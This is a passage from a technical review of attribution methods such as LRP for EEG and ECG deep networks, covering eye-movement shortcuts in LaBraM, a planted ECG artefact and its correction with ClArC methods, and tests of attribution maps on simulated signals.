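The LRP rule from the background section divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to activation times a fixed weight. An attention layer has no such fixed weight between patches. It computes a new vector for patch i as

o_i = Σ_j a_ij · v_j

where v_j is a vector computed from patch j, and a_ij is the attention that patch i gives to patch j. The network computes a_ij by comparing the two patches and then scaling the results with a function called softmax, so that they sum to 1 over all j. Both factors in the product therefore depend on the input.

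Attention-aware LRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) splits the relevance of the product of an attention weight a_ij and a value v equally between the two factors. If a_ij = 0.5 and v = 4, the product is 2 and each factor receives a relevance of 1. Gradient times input would give each factor 2, for a total of twice the output. The method then passes the attention weight's share back through a linear approximation of the softmax to the patches that the network compared. A patch can thus receive relevance both for its own content and for directing attention to another patch.

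Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues used this method for the attention layers and the γ variant of LRP, with γ = 0.25, for the convolutional layers. At the input, they used a rule that distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights and does not use the voltage. The constant shift that changed the maps of Kindermans and colleagues would therefore not change these maps.

### A check on heartbeats

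The researchers checked the method on a task with a known answer by training LaBraM to find heartbeats in EEG. The network had to decide whether each sample fell within a 20-millisecond window around an R peak. The recordings came from people in virtual-reality scenes who wore an EEG cap and ECG electrodes. Earlier work had found that the heart's voltage in the EEG is largest at the electrodes closest to the heart.

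Balanced accuracy was 75.0%. Relevance was concentrated at Iz, an electrode low on the back of the head and the one in this cap nearest to the heart. The maps were the same in all five runs, except that some had their signs reversed.

The heartbeat result is good evidence that LRP can find the right electrode in a network like LaBraM when one electrode dominates. It is a fairly easy test, though, because the heart is the only source in the recording that provides a cue to the heartbeat. In the fist task, the hand area of the brain, the eyes and the visual response to the target could all provide cues to the answer, and their voltages overlap on the scalp. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues also don't report how well the network performs without Iz.

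### Forehead maps and temple maps

Most runs on the fist task scored close to chance, which is 50%. Average balanced accuracy was 50.2% with frozen weights, 51.0% from scratch and 62.5% with finetuning. Two of the five finetuned runs passed 70%, while the other three did about as badly as the frozen and from-scratch runs. A classical method, which finds combinations of channels whose power differs between the two classes, scored 57.6%.

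In the maps from the runs near chance, relevance was concentrated on the forehead electrodes. In the two successful runs, it was on temporal and frontal electrodes towards the side of the head, and it differed between left and right, as one might expect for a left-or-right task. But Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues point out that the outermost temporal electrodes are closer to parts of the motor cortex linked with eye movement than to the hand area. They suspect that even the successful networks use brain activity related to moving the eyes.

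They supported this reading of the maps with statistics. For each of the 15 runs, they took the absolute values of the map's scores and scaled them to sum to 1, and they compared each electrode's 15 values with those of all the other electrodes. Eleven electrodes had significantly more relevance than the rest: seven on the forehead (Fp1, Fpz, Fp2, AF3, AF4, AF7 and AF8), plus F5, F7, F8 and T9. AF7's median share was 4.7%, about three times what an even distribution over 64 electrodes would give.

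However, 13 of these 15 runs scored near chance, so the test mostly describes networks that had learned nothing useful about new people. In a separate analysis, the relevance of FT7, an electrode just in front of the left temple, rose with the test score across runs (Spearman's rank correlation 0.825, adjusted p = 0.0098). Finetuning may explain part of this correlation, since it raised the average score and may also have moved relevance to FT7 for a reason unrelated to the score.

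A network that had learned to detect the direction of a glance from the forehead electrodes should have done well on new people, because the voltage of the eye works the same way in everyone, but the runs with forehead maps scored poorly. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues describe these runs as overfitted to eye artefacts, and the training loss had indeed converged in every run. The networks may have memorised individual training trials by their blinks and other large, irregular voltages, which are strongest on the forehead. That would explain both the maps and the poor scores. But it wouldn't be a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues, whose definition requires a rule that also works on test data of the same kind, so only the successful runs could have learned one.

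High relevance at forehead electrodes can also reflect useful processing, because a network can clean the other channels by subtracting the eye signal those electrodes record.

### Training without the suspected electrodes

To test their suspicion about the successful runs, the researchers trained 20 new networks without electrodes T9, T7, FT7, FC5 and C5 on the left side of the head and the five matching electrodes on the right. They trained another 20 with only these ten electrodes and 20 with all electrodes.

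Median balanced accuracy was 73.6% with all electrodes and 53.0% without the suspected ten, a significant difference (p = .028). The means are closer, at 66.4% and 58.4%, because runs tend either to succeed or to stay near chance. Even with all electrodes, a quarter of the runs scored below 54.5%. The test statistic implies that a randomly chosen network with all electrodes beats a randomly chosen one without the ten about 70% of the time. The effect is clear, but some networks evidently learned the task without these electrodes.

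With only the ten suspected electrodes, the finetuned networks averaged 63.5% accuracy, nearly as high as with all 64 electrodes. These ten therefore carry most of the information the networks can use, and the attribution maps had highlighted the right region.

The ablation is weaker evidence of where the signal comes from. One possible source is the voltage of the eyeballs themselves. Participants in *Recognition of Brain Waves of Left and Right Hand Movement Imagery* (2015) steered a plane on a screen by imagining hand movements, and the researchers told them to turn their eyes in the same direction so that the eye signals would make the two classes easier to separate. The researchers note that F7 and F8 record these signals well.

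But Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues kept F7, F8 and all the forehead electrodes. If the successful networks had depended on voltage from the eyeballs, the retrained ones should have been able to detect it at those electrodes, but most of them stayed near chance. This is some evidence that the signal came from closer to the temples rather than from the eyeballs. It isn't conclusive, because LaBraM often fails to learn the task even with every electrode.

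The researchers suggest that a source closer to the temples could be the brain's control of the eyes, but it could also be muscle activity or the hand area itself. C5 and C6 are right next to C3 and C4, where one would look for hand movements, and the skull spreads each source's voltage over many electrodes. In their own movement experiments, Širca and colleagues count six of the ten suspected electrodes (T7, T8, T9, T10, C5 and C6) as part of the region where the intended signal should be.

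Two controls would have made the ablation more informative. Removing ten other electrodes would have shown how much of the drop comes from having fewer channels, and removing the forehead electrodes would have most directly tested the part of the hypothesis about the eyes. The paper also describes only one split of participants into training and test sets. If all 60 networks used this split, the results depend on the same ten or eleven test participants.

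### Do the maps follow the network?

An ablation with retraining shows what a new network can learn from the remaining electrodes. To find out whether a map describes the network it came from, one has to change the input of that same network. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues did this with a measure called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). It replaces channels one after another, starting with the most relevant, and records how far the output moves:

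AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ sign(f(x)) · Σ_s [f(x) − f(x_s)] ⟩, with s running from 1 to L

Here f(x) is the output for the original trial, x_s is the trial after s channels have lost their signal, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all test trials. The network has a single output, positive for one fist and negative for the other, so the sign factor makes a shift towards the opposite decision count as positive in both cases. If an output of 2 falls to 1, 0 and −1 in three steps, the drops are 1, 2 and 3, and the AOPC is 6/4 = 1.5. If a map ranks the channels well, the output drops early and the AOPC is high.

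The researchers ran ten steps on the best finetuned network, with 596 test trials:

| Order in which channels were replaced | AOPC |
|---|---|
| LRP, separate order for each trial | 0.804 |
| LRP, one order from the averaged map | 0.393 |
| Gradient times input, separate order for each trial | 0.340 |
| Gradient times input, one order from the averaged map | 0.096 |
| Random order | 0.052 |

LRP clearly does better than gradient times input in the AOPC test. The test replaced channels with a mean across channels, which is close to zero in these data because the researchers had already subtracted the average of all electrodes. A replaced channel is therefore nearly a flat line, which the network never saw in training and which can disturb it for reasons unrelated to the missing information. When Širca and colleagues set about half of the channels, chosen at random, to zero, LaBraM lost an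 average of 7.7 percentage points over eight tasks, but it lost only 2.0 when they left the same channels out of the input. In the AOPC test, however, replacing just as many channels in random order barely changed the output, so flat lines alone can't explain LRP's high score.

A high AOPC doesn't show that a network uses the right physiology. A network that relied entirely on eye movements would also get a high AOPC, as long as its attribution map ranked the eye electrodes first.

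The averaged maps sometimes come out with all their signs reversed from one run to the next, so the researchers interpret only the size of the relevance. They don't explain the reversals, but averaging over both classes may be the cause. Suppose one electrode reads +1 when the eyes turn left and −1 when they turn right, and the network multiplies it by 3. Its relevance is 3 on left trials and −3 on right trials, so the average is 0 even though the electrode decides every trial. The size and sign of what remains in the averaged map may depend on whether a run leans slightly towards one class. Such cancellation could have hidden important electrodes. In the test, however, the averaged LRP map scored 0.393, far above random order, so it kept a good part of the information, though less than half of what the separate maps gave.

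### Arousal and valence

The same study used LaBraM to predict the emotions of 41 people from the virtual-reality recordings. As they watched scenes ranging from horrifying to peaceful, they used a thumb on a touchpad to rate their arousal (how excited they felt) and valence (how positive or negative they felt). LaBraM predicted whether each rating was above or below that person's median. Its balanced accuracy was around 55% for both arousal and valence, about the same as the classical method's.

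In the arousal maps, relevance was high at P6, at the right rear of the head, in line with earlier research on arousal. It was also high at four electrodes near the top of the head (Cz, C2, FC2 and CP2), above the region that prepares and controls movement. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues propose that the network may detect the thumb movements people made to give their ratings, or that high arousal may put the motor system in a state of readiness. They lean towards readiness because people also rated valence with the thumb, yet the valence maps lack the central cluster.

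That argument is reasonable but doesn't rule out an effect of thumb movement. People may have moved their thumbs more, or differently, to rate arousal than to rate valence. Counting thumb movements in high- and low-arousal segments would be a simple check.

The valence maps are even less clear. Relevance was most consistent at electrodes on the left temple, and some also appeared at electrodes on the back of the head. Only one of these electrodes, T7, matches earlier findings on valence, and most are close to face and neck muscles. The researchers draw no conclusion from these maps.

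The arousal and valence maps were about as consistent across runs as those for the fist task. In the fist task, the experiment's design suggested a specific shortcut, which Širca and colleagues tested by removing electrodes. The emotion maps had no equally specific alternative explanation, and nobody ran an ablation on them.

### The same dataset in a larger comparison

Širca and colleagues tested six foundation models, including LaBraM, and a small conventional network on ten EEG tasks. They too used attention-aware LRP, but averaged absolute relevance, which keeps relevance for different classes from cancelling out. They concluded that relevance generally falls on the regions expected from neurophysiology.

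This sounds like the opposite of what Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues found, but Širca and colleagues left the PhysioNet movement tasks out of their maps. They cite *Assessing the capabilities of large brainwave foundation models* (2025), which looked for artefacts that give away the class in various EEG datasets, as having identified eye-movement contamination there. Their own experiments also gave them reason for concern. They set groups of electrodes to zero in the test data, choosing either the central region or a comparison region made up of forehead and occipital electrodes. LaBraM lost this much balanced accuracy, in percentage points:

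| Task | Central region set to zero | Forehead and occipital region set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Real movement, High-Gamma dataset | 32.3 | 5.5 |
| Imagined movement, Korea University dataset | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Real movement, PhysioNet | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| Imagined movement, PhysioNet | 2.4 | 8.3 |

On the High-Gamma data, LaBraM depends mainly on the central electrodes, as it should. On the PhysioNet data, the pattern is reversed, and for imagined movement it is reversed in all six networks that the researchers analysed after dropping one foundation model that failed to learn most tasks. This reversal is probably the best evidence that the dataset itself is flawed, since it doesn't depend on any attribution map or on one model's peculiarities.

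This result doesn't prove that the eyes are responsible. The comparison region includes the back of the head, above the visual cortex, where a target on one side of the screen produces a stronger response on the opposite side of the brain. A network could use that response even if the person never moved their eyes, and doing so would be just as much of a shortcut.

The table also does not fit well with the ablation by Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues. The central region contains six of their ten suspected electrodes, yet setting all of it to zero lowered LaBraM's score by at most 3 points on the PhysioNet tasks. The experiments differ, however, in that Širca and colleagues used four classes instead of two, kept real and imagined movement apart and did not retrain. The decisive signal might also come from the other four electrodes (FT7, FT8, FC5 and FC6), which belong to neither of their regions.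 FT7 is the electrode whose relevance rose with the test score.

A plausible map can hide a problem, as LaBraM's does on the Korea University data. The map has the expected peak in the centre, along with relevance on the forehead that Širca and colleagues consider consistent with eye movements. The forehead relevance may look minor on the map, but LaBraM lost as much accuracy without the comparison region as without the central one. Širca and colleagues call a plausible map necessary but not sufficient for trusting a network.

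### Eye movements in other movement studies

Concern about eye movements in this field is older than foundation models. Bibián and colleagues showed in 2021 that eye and head movements can inflate the accuracy of EEG classifiers in a reaching task, and suggested that several earlier studies might have the same problem. Ofner, Pereira and colleagues (2022), who had written one of those studies, replied in *Comment on "On the Extraction of Purely Motor EEG Neural Correlates"*. They agreed with the general warning but doubted that the new experiment supported this conclusion about their own work. Their point also applies to the PhysioNet data, because showing that eye movements can reveal the answer in one experiment doesn't show that they did so in another.

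Other datasets have better safeguards. In one, described in *Review of the BCI Competition IV*, a cross stays on the screen throughout the trial to give people something to look at, and an arrow shows which movement to imagine. Each session starts with about five minutes of recording, some of it during deliberate eye movements, so that researchers can estimate how the eyes affect each channel. The arrow may still produce different responses for different classes, a possibility that *Human-AI Teaming Using Large Language Models* (2025) raises for a widely used imagery dataset.

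A new recording could separate the imagined hand from the target's position by showing the target on the side opposite the fist in half of the trials, with a colour to tell people whether to imagine moving the fist on the target's side or the other one. A network that had learned from the existing PhysioNet data to rely on eye movements, or on the visual response to the target, would then predict the wrong fist in the opposite-side trials.

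## Noise planted in one ECG lead, then found and unlearned

Nobody knows for certain which signal acts as the shortcut in the imagined-movement recordings. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, avoided this problem by planting a shortcut. They added an artificial disturbance to one ECG lead in half of the recordings with left ventricular hypertrophy (LVH), a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, and in no other recordings. When they later added the disturbance to every test recording, the trained network wrongly diagnosed LVH in 43% of the recordings without LVH. Analysing the network's relevance scores revealed the disturbance, and the best corrections cut this rate to 2%. It is less clear whether the corrected network can still recognise LVH, because the published scores would hardly change if it couldn't.

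### PTB-XL and the planted plateau

The recordings come from PTB-XL, a public collection of clinical ECGs. *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2020) describes 21,837 twelve-lead recordings of ten seconds each, from 18,885 patients. They were recorded at 51 sites between 1989 and 1996, on eleven types of device. A recording can have several diagnoses, and the recommended split keeps all of a patient's recordings in the same subset. LVH occurs in 2,137 recordings, so Pahde and colleagues altered a little over 1,000, about 5% of the collection.

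They call the disturbance static noise, but it is a constant high value in the first second of lead II, which looks like a plateau on the trace. It takes up one second of ten in one lead of twelve, or 1/120 of the input.

In LVH, the thicker heart muscle produces larger voltages. A common rule, the Sokolow–Lyon index, adds the height of the R peak in lead V5 to the depth of the S wave (the dip after the R peak) in V1. A sum above 3.5 millivolts suggests LVH. In *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, Wagner and colleagues trained the same type of network on PTB-XL without planted noise, and the relevance for LVH was highest at the R peaks in V5, V1 and V6. A network that bases the diagnosis on the first second of lead II is therefore using the wrong evidence.

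The network is a one-dimensional XResNet50, a deep convolutional network that gives a score for each of 23 diagnoses.

### False alarms

On unaltered test recordings, the network's accuracy was 0.96 and its false positive rate for LVH was 0.00. With the plateau added to every test recording, accuracy fell only to 0.94, but the false positive rate rose to 0.43.

The paper doesn't define accuracy, but these numbers fit an average over 23 yes-or-no decisions per recording. About 90% of recordings don't have LVH, and each false alarm makes one of the 23 decisions wrong, so the expected drop in accuracy is 0.43 × 0.9 / 23, or just under 0.02. On this reading, accuracy is much less informative than the false positive rate, and even 0.96 is unimpressive. The counts in PTB-XL give an average of about 1.4 of these diagnoses per recording, so a program that always answered "no" would be right about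 94% of the time.

The network also doesn't seem to rely on the plateau alone. Every training recording with a plateau had LVH, yet adding a plateau to other recordings triggers the diagnosis less than half the time. The network had to learn some other cue for the LVH recordings without a plateau, and normal-looking beats probably still count against the diagnosis.

### Looking for the plateau in the relevance scores

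Pahde and colleagues follow a four-step procedure called Reveal2Revise: find a suspicious strategy, build a model of it, correct the network, and test it again. They can repeat the steps until no problem remains.

Reading attribution maps one at a time is slow and depends on an observant reader. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), introduced by Lapuschkin and colleagues, compares maps pairwise and clusters similar ones, so a person only has to inspect the clusters. Clustering maps of the input works best when an artefact is always in the same place. Anders and colleagues' extended version can also use the relevance that LRP assigns to hidden-layer neurons as it works back to the input.

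Suppose three hidden neurons respond to tall R peaks, wide QRS complexes and the plateau, and three recordings give them relevance scores of (4, 1, 0), (8, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 5). Cosine distance, a common measure of difference, is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of scores. It is 0 for the first two recordings, because their scores have the same proportions, and about 0.81 for the first and third. The third recording would therefore go in a different group.

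Pahde and colleagues applied SpRAy to the last convolutional layer, using only LVH recordings so that the groups wouldn't just reflect different diagnoses. The recordings with the plateau formed a coherent group, but it wasn't an outlier. The researchers suggest that the shortcut was too common to look unusual, since half of the LVH recordings contained it. In endoscopy images, they planted a timestamp in only 10% of the disease class, and the altered images formed a clear outlier group. That fits their explanation, although the type of data and the network also differed.

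They then compared neurons instead of recordings, counting two neurons as similar if they tended to be relevant in the same recordings. A small group of neurons, including numbers 125 and 180, stood apart and clearly responded to the plateau. With the endoscopy pictures, by contrast, the neurons for the timestamp formed a coherent group but were not clearly outliers. Searching for outliers among only recordings or only neurons could therefore miss a shortcut.

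Prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), which don't depend on outliers, fit Gaussian clusters to the hidden-layer relevance scores of one class. The centre of each cluster is treated as a prototype, a typical way the network reaches the diagnosis. One LVH prototype had high relevance for neurons 125 and 180. It covered 50% of the class's test recordings, the same share that the researchers had altered.

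A person still has to decide whether a cluster of attribution maps reflects a shortcut. When Wagner and colleagues clustered maps from PTB-XL, the groups matched a valid medical distinction, between infarctions (areas of damage from a blocked artery) at the front and the underside of the heart. The maps separated the two better than the ECGs did. In Pahde and colleagues' experiment, the flat plateau was easy to recognise as an artefact, and they already knew it was there.

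### The plateau as a direction in a hidden layer

The second step needs examples with and without the artefact. From these, the researchers compute a concept activation vector h, a direction in the space of a hidden layer's activations a(x) that stands for the artefact. The usual method trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations and takes its weights as h. Each recording then gets a bias score:

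s = h · a(x)

An expert checks the recordings with the highest scores, corrects their labels if necessary, and recomputes h, so a few known examples can lead to many more.

An alternative is the pattern-based vector, which is the covariance between the activations and the artefact label, divided by the variance of the label. For a yes-or-no label, this equals the average activation with the artefact minus the average without it.

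The two vectors can differ considerably. Suppose one neuron responds to both the plateau and tall R peaks, and a second responds only to tall R peaks. If r is the strength of the R peaks, the activations are (r + 1, r) with the plateau and (r, r) without it. A good classifier uses h = (1, −1), because this gives a score of 1 with the plateau and 0 without it, whatever r is. But the plateau changes only the first neuron, so the correct direction is (1, 0). The difference between the two groups' average activations gives this direction as long as R peaks are equally tall on average in both groups.

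Pahde and colleagues therefore recommend the classifier's vector for finding affected examples and the pattern-based one for removing an artefact. The condition about R peaks matters here because only LVH recordings contained the plateau in training. If the comparison group included all other patients, the difference between the averages would contain some of the real signs of LVH, and removing that difference would harm the diagnosis.

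The vector h can also help locate the artefact. LRP normally starts from the score for a diagnosis, but here it starts from the neuron-by-neuron product of a(x) and h. With activations (5, 4) and h = (1, −1), the starting relevance is (5, −4), which sums to the bias score of 1. The resulting map shows which parts of the recording contribute to that score, and a threshold turns it into a mask.

Pahde and colleagues measured the accuracy of such maps only on images. When they planted a timestamp in the images, up to 74% of the relevance fell on it. When they planted a black circle that imitated the view through a microscope, the networks responded mainly to its edge, so the masks missed most of the area. For the ECG correction that needed a mask, they used the known position of the plateau.

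### Four corrections

Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) continues training with an extra penalty:

L = L_class + λ · (∇_x log f(x) ∘ m)²

L_class is the usual classification loss, and the mask m is 1 where the artefact is and 0 elsewhere. The penalty, weighted by λ, grows when small changes to the marked part of the signal would change the output.

RR-ClArC moves the penalty to a hidden layer:

L = L_class + λ · (∇_a f(a(x)) · h)²

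The method discourages the network from changing its output when activations move along the artefact's direction. It needs no mask, so it also works for artefacts without a definite location.

P-ClArC, which Anders and colleagues proposed, involves no further training of the network. It changes the activations whenever the network processes a recording:

a′(x) = a(x) − c(x) · h

Researchers usually choose c(x) so that the activation along h equals the average for clean recordings. Suppose that average is 2 in the two-neuron example, with h = (1, 0). A recording with the plateau and r = 4 then changes from (5, 4) to (2, 4). This removes the effect of the plateau, but also half of the first neuron's response to tall R peaks. A clean recording with r = 4 loses the same half, changing from (4, 4) to (2, 4). Pahde and colleagues call such losses collateral damage. Removing any other direction,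 such as one tied to the recording device, carries the same risk.

The reactive form, rP-ClArC, reduces the damage by applying the correction only under certain conditions, such as when the concept vector indicates that the artefact is present. The clean recording in the example would stay at (4, 4).

Anders and colleagues also proposed A-ClArC, which adds the artefact to training examples from every class so that it no longer predicts any of them. A plateau would be easy to add, but Pahde and colleagues didn't include A-ClArC in their ECG comparison.

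### Before and after correction

The table gives the ECG results. "Noisy" means that every test recording contains the plateau.

| Network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | LVH false positive rate, clean | LVH false positive rate, noisy | Share of relevance in first second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| RRR | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
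| RR-ClArC | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| P-ClArC | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| rP-ClArC | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.28 |

The false positive rate on noisy recordings is the most direct evidence, since the researchers added the plateau themselves and observed the effect. Both forms of P-ClArC nearly eliminate the false positives, and RR-ClArC removes most of them. RRR does much worse, even when it is given the exact position of the plateau.

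The form of the RRR penalty may be part of the reason. If the output f is a probability computed with a sigmoid from a raw score z, the gradient of log f is (1 − f) times the gradient of z. Where the plateau has pushed the probability to 0.99, this factor is 0.01, and because the penalty squares the gradient, it is one ten-thousandth of what it would be if computed on z. The penalty would then be weakest in the recordings where the plateau has the most influence. Pahde and colleagues did not test this explanation.

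RRR also raised the share of relevance in the first second, from 0.48 to 0.57, while reducing the false alarms. This measure is rather crude because it covers the first second of all twelve leads, including ordinary heartbeats, and can rise just because relevance falls elsewhere. An even spread over ten seconds would give a share of 0.10. With P-ClArC, the share is still 0.28, although adding the plateau causes hardly any false alarms, so someone who had only the attribution maps would probably underestimate how well this correction worked.

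Anders and colleagues warn that a penalty on the explanation might improve the attribution map without correcting the network. Earlier work had shown that a network can be altered to produce almost any map while its predictions stay the same.

Another measure, TCAV, was even less useful for identifying the problem. It is the share of recordings with the artefact in which a small step along h would raise the diagnosis score. A value of 0.5 means no consistent effect, so Pahde and colleagues report the distance from 0.5. That distance was only 0.06 for the uncorrected network and rose to 0.10 after P-ClArC. TCAV uses only whether a small step would raise or lower the score, so it can miss a strong effect that has already levelled off.

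Wagner and colleagues were more cautious with TCAV. They computed 100 scores from ten trained networks, with ten concept vectors each, and ignored a result if the middle half of the scores was too spread out or included 0.5. By these criteria, they found that their networks consistently used cardiologists' rules, including the Sokolow–Lyon index for LVH.

### Can the corrected network still detect LVH?

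Clean accuracy was 0.96 after every correction, but it would barely change even if the network stopped detecting LVH, which is only one of 23 diagnoses and occurs in about a tenth of the recordings. A network that never diagnosed LVH would lose at most 0.1/23, or about 0.004, in average accuracy, which could be lost in rounding. Its false positive rate for LVH would be 0.00. Checking whether the corrections did harm requires the proportion of LVH patients whom the network still identifies, with and without the plateau, which is missing from the results.

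That number matters because P-ClArC can lower accuracy on clean images. In VGG16, a type of network, it lowered accuracy on clean pictures of skin lesions from 0.85 to 0.42, while the reactive form kept it at 0.84. In an experiment with artificially brightened chest X-rays, P-ClArC lowered another network's clean accuracy from 0.81 to 0.72, and the reactive form again avoided the loss. Pahde and colleagues add that a network edited without retraining cannot learn a better strategy to replace the one it lost.

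### How realistic is the plateau?

Like a natural shortcut, the plateau appeared alongside valid signs of the class, because Pahde and colleagues kept the true labels and altered only real LVH recordings. Anders and colleagues distinguish natural Clever Hans artefacts from backdoors, which an attacker creates by adding a trigger to examples from other classes and changing their labels. A natural artefact has less influence on the network and is harder to detect, because the network can usually learn from valid signs too.

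The plateau is unusually convenient because it always has the same shape and position, and in training it never occurs without LVH. It is also physically odd. Lead II is the voltage at the left leg minus the voltage at the right arm, and it equals the sum of leads I and III. A loose electrode changes several leads but preserves this relation, while altering lead II alone breaks it. The network might have learned to detect this mismatch as well as the plateau.

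Real disturbances in PTB-XL are more varied than the planted noise. A technical expert who reviewed the recordings noted static noise or mains hum in 14.9% of them, a drifting baseline in 7.4%, bursts of noise in 2.8% and electrode problems in 0.14%. The dataset's creators also removed spikes caused by switching devices on and off at the beginning and end of some recordings. If these spikes had occurred more often with one diagnosis, they could have become a real shortcut in much the same place as the plateau. Comparing the expert's notes with the diagnoses would be an easy way to look for possible shortcuts.

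Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza (2026), in *Mixed Signals*, planted more realistic artefacts in PTB-XL: mains hum, a calibration pulse at the start, and a filter that removes detail above about 20 hertz. They trained a separate network for each artefact, which they added to 98% of recordings with infarction and 2% of the others. The filter affects the whole recording, so no mask could isolate it. They tested the networks on new data in which half of the recordings contained the artefact, regardless of diagnosis.

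They then asked a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to find and repair the fault. It could run the network on recordings and on signals it designed, and it had labels for 500 recordings. It correctly named all three artefacts and edited the network's weights directly. The edits reduced the share of infarction predictions that the artefact flipped from 75–91% to 0–2%, and raised the AUROC for infarction from 0.67–0.69 to 0.84–0.86.

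As a control, Varam and colleagues included a clean network that did worse only because the new patients had more severe conditions. The language model didn't wrongly report an artefact in this case. However, its instructions gave it a strong hint by stating that reliance on anything that doesn't come from the heart is a defect, and each case was run only once. Still, the experiment extends the evidence from an obvious plateau to artefacts spread over the whole signal.

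### Real artefacts found with attribution maps

Pahde and colleagues found real artefacts only in their image collections, such as rulers and plasters next to skin lesions. Another was the pacemaker, which is more common in chest X-rays of people with an enlarged heart. SpRAy placed X-rays with pacemakers in a clear outlier group. PCX had clearly identified the planted ECG plateau, but it produced no distinct prototype for this real artefact. A neuron that seemed to respond to pacemakers was relevant in all the prototypes.

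There is less evidence of real artefacts in ECG maps. The signal mean that Vielhaben and colleagues found is only a suspected shortcut. *A Conceptual Framework for Establishing Trust in Real World Intelligent Systems* (2021) shows an LRP map of a single ECG with negative relevance at the beginning of lead V6, where breathing had changed the distance between the heart and the electrode. The paper calls this Clever Hans behaviour. But the network's diagnosis was correct, so the negative relevance means the breathing pattern counted against the right answer. One recording also can't show whether such patterns are more common in people with the disease.

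*Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification* (Bender, Beinecke and colleagues, 2022) studies a network trained on more than two million Brazilian ECGs, using recordings from China and from PTB-XL. On average, the network's relevance scores agreed well with textbook criteria. For example, a visible P wave counted against atrial fibrillation, a rhythm disorder in which P waves are absent. The paper also reports that brief noise can receive relevance while the network ignores valid features and gives the wrong diagnosis. This shows a real artefact interfering with a network, but it isn't evidence of a shortcut.

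## Attribution maps tested on signals where the answer is known

Pahde and colleagues could judge their relevance scores because they had planted the plateau themselves. Other researchers have used known answers to grade the attribution methods. In simulated EEG, LRP and the related method DeepLift located the planted signal well, while several popular methods produced almost the same map for a trained network as for one with random weights. A comparable test on real ECGs favoured the plain gradient, which had failed on EEG. A more basic problem is that a network may need a channel that contains only noise, because it can subtract that noise from another channel. A correct map then gives high relevance to a channel that carries no information about the label.

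### Planted waves in simulated EEG

For the EEG test, *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG* (Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal, 2023) used a program that places artificial sources inside a model of the head and calculates the voltage each one produces at the electrodes. Every example was one second long, with 62 channels and 250 samples per second. Noise from dozens of random places in the brain imitated background activity and had about 2 to 200 times the power of the planted signal.

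They trained separate networks for three tasks:

- Timing: four classes of brief wave, which differed in when they occurred, whether they were positive or negative, and where in the brain they came from.
- Frequency: four classes of short burst, from 3–8 hertz up to 30–58 hertz.
- Location: signals from the left or the right half of the brain.

With the least noise, the networks were right at least 98% of the time. With the most noise, accuracy was 74% for timing and 42% for frequency (chance is 25%), and 72% for location (chance is 50%).

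The comparison covered twelve attribution methods, including the plain gradient, gradient times input and LRP. DeepLift is similar to LRP but measures each neuron's activation relative to its activation for a reference input, here a flat line at zero. Like integrated gradients, it therefore still works when the output has levelled off. GradCAM weights the outputs of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients, drops negative values and stretches the result to the length of the input. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values at steps along the way back through the network.

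For timing and frequency, the score was the share of the map's relevance that fell inside the planted signal. A map with 8 units of relevance, 6 of them on the planted wave, scores 0.75. Every electrode picks up some of the signal, so for location the researchers compared the whole scalp map with the true one.

DeepLift scored highest on timing and frequency, closely followed by LRP and gradient times input. GradCAM was among the best for location but poor for timing, because the network's pooling layers halve the time resolution four times. One value in the last layer therefore covers 16 samples, or 64 milliseconds, while the shortest planted waves lasted about 50 milliseconds. GradCAM's accuracy for location also fell faster than that of other methods when the noise was strongest.

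In these data, only the planted signal distinguished the classes, and there were no eye movements or muscle activity. The test therefore shows whether a method can find the only useful cue, which is easier than showing which of several cues a network relies on most. The score may also be slightly unfair, because it counts relevance just before and after a wave as an error. The background noise changes slowly, so those samples help to estimate the noise underneath the wave, and a network that subtracts this estimate is using them.

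### Maps from networks that have learned nothing

A map can score well without depending on the network, because a method that highlights whatever stands out in the input will mark a planted wave even when the network ignores it. To check for this, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers and, separately, trained a classifier on shuffled labels (*Sanity checks for saliency maps*, 2018). A map that describes the network should change a great deal in both cases. According to a summary by Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal, many maps hardly changed, and only the plain gradient and GradCAM passed.

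On simulated EEG, GradCAM passed again, along with DeepLift, LRP and gradient times input. The plain gradient located the planted signals fairly well but failed because its maps looked much the same after randomisation, as did those of guided backpropagation and several other methods. This mattered because the plain gradient was the most common method in the 33 studies explaining deep networks for EEG that the same researchers had found in a 2021 literature search.

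The signs of the scores may explain part of the difference between methods. Suppose randomising the weights changes a map from (4, −4, 1, −1) to (4, 4, −1, −1). The correlation between the two maps is 0. Without the signs, both maps become (4, 4, 1, 1), and the correlation is 1. LRP, DeepLift and gradient times input keep the signs, while many researchers drop them from plain gradients. A method can therefore fail the check because it reports only the size of the relevance, even if its signed scores depend on the network.

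Passing is a low bar in any case. GradCAM passed and still blurred the timing of the waves.

### Wave heights and heartbeat pictures

Wagner and colleagues tested attribution maps on real ECGs by training networks to output the height of one wave (the P wave, R peak or T wave) in each of the twelve leads. The output for the height of the P wave in lead V1, for example, should depend mainly on the P wave in that lead. They trained two types of network on each wave, six experiments in all, and compared the plain gradient, integrated gradients, LRP and GradCAM.

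According to the paper's text, only the plain gradient put its highest relevance near the correct wave in all six experiments. The other three methods favoured the R peak even when the network was measuring the P or T wave. This is not quite consistent with a caption to the same results, which describes all four methods as favouring the QRS complex.

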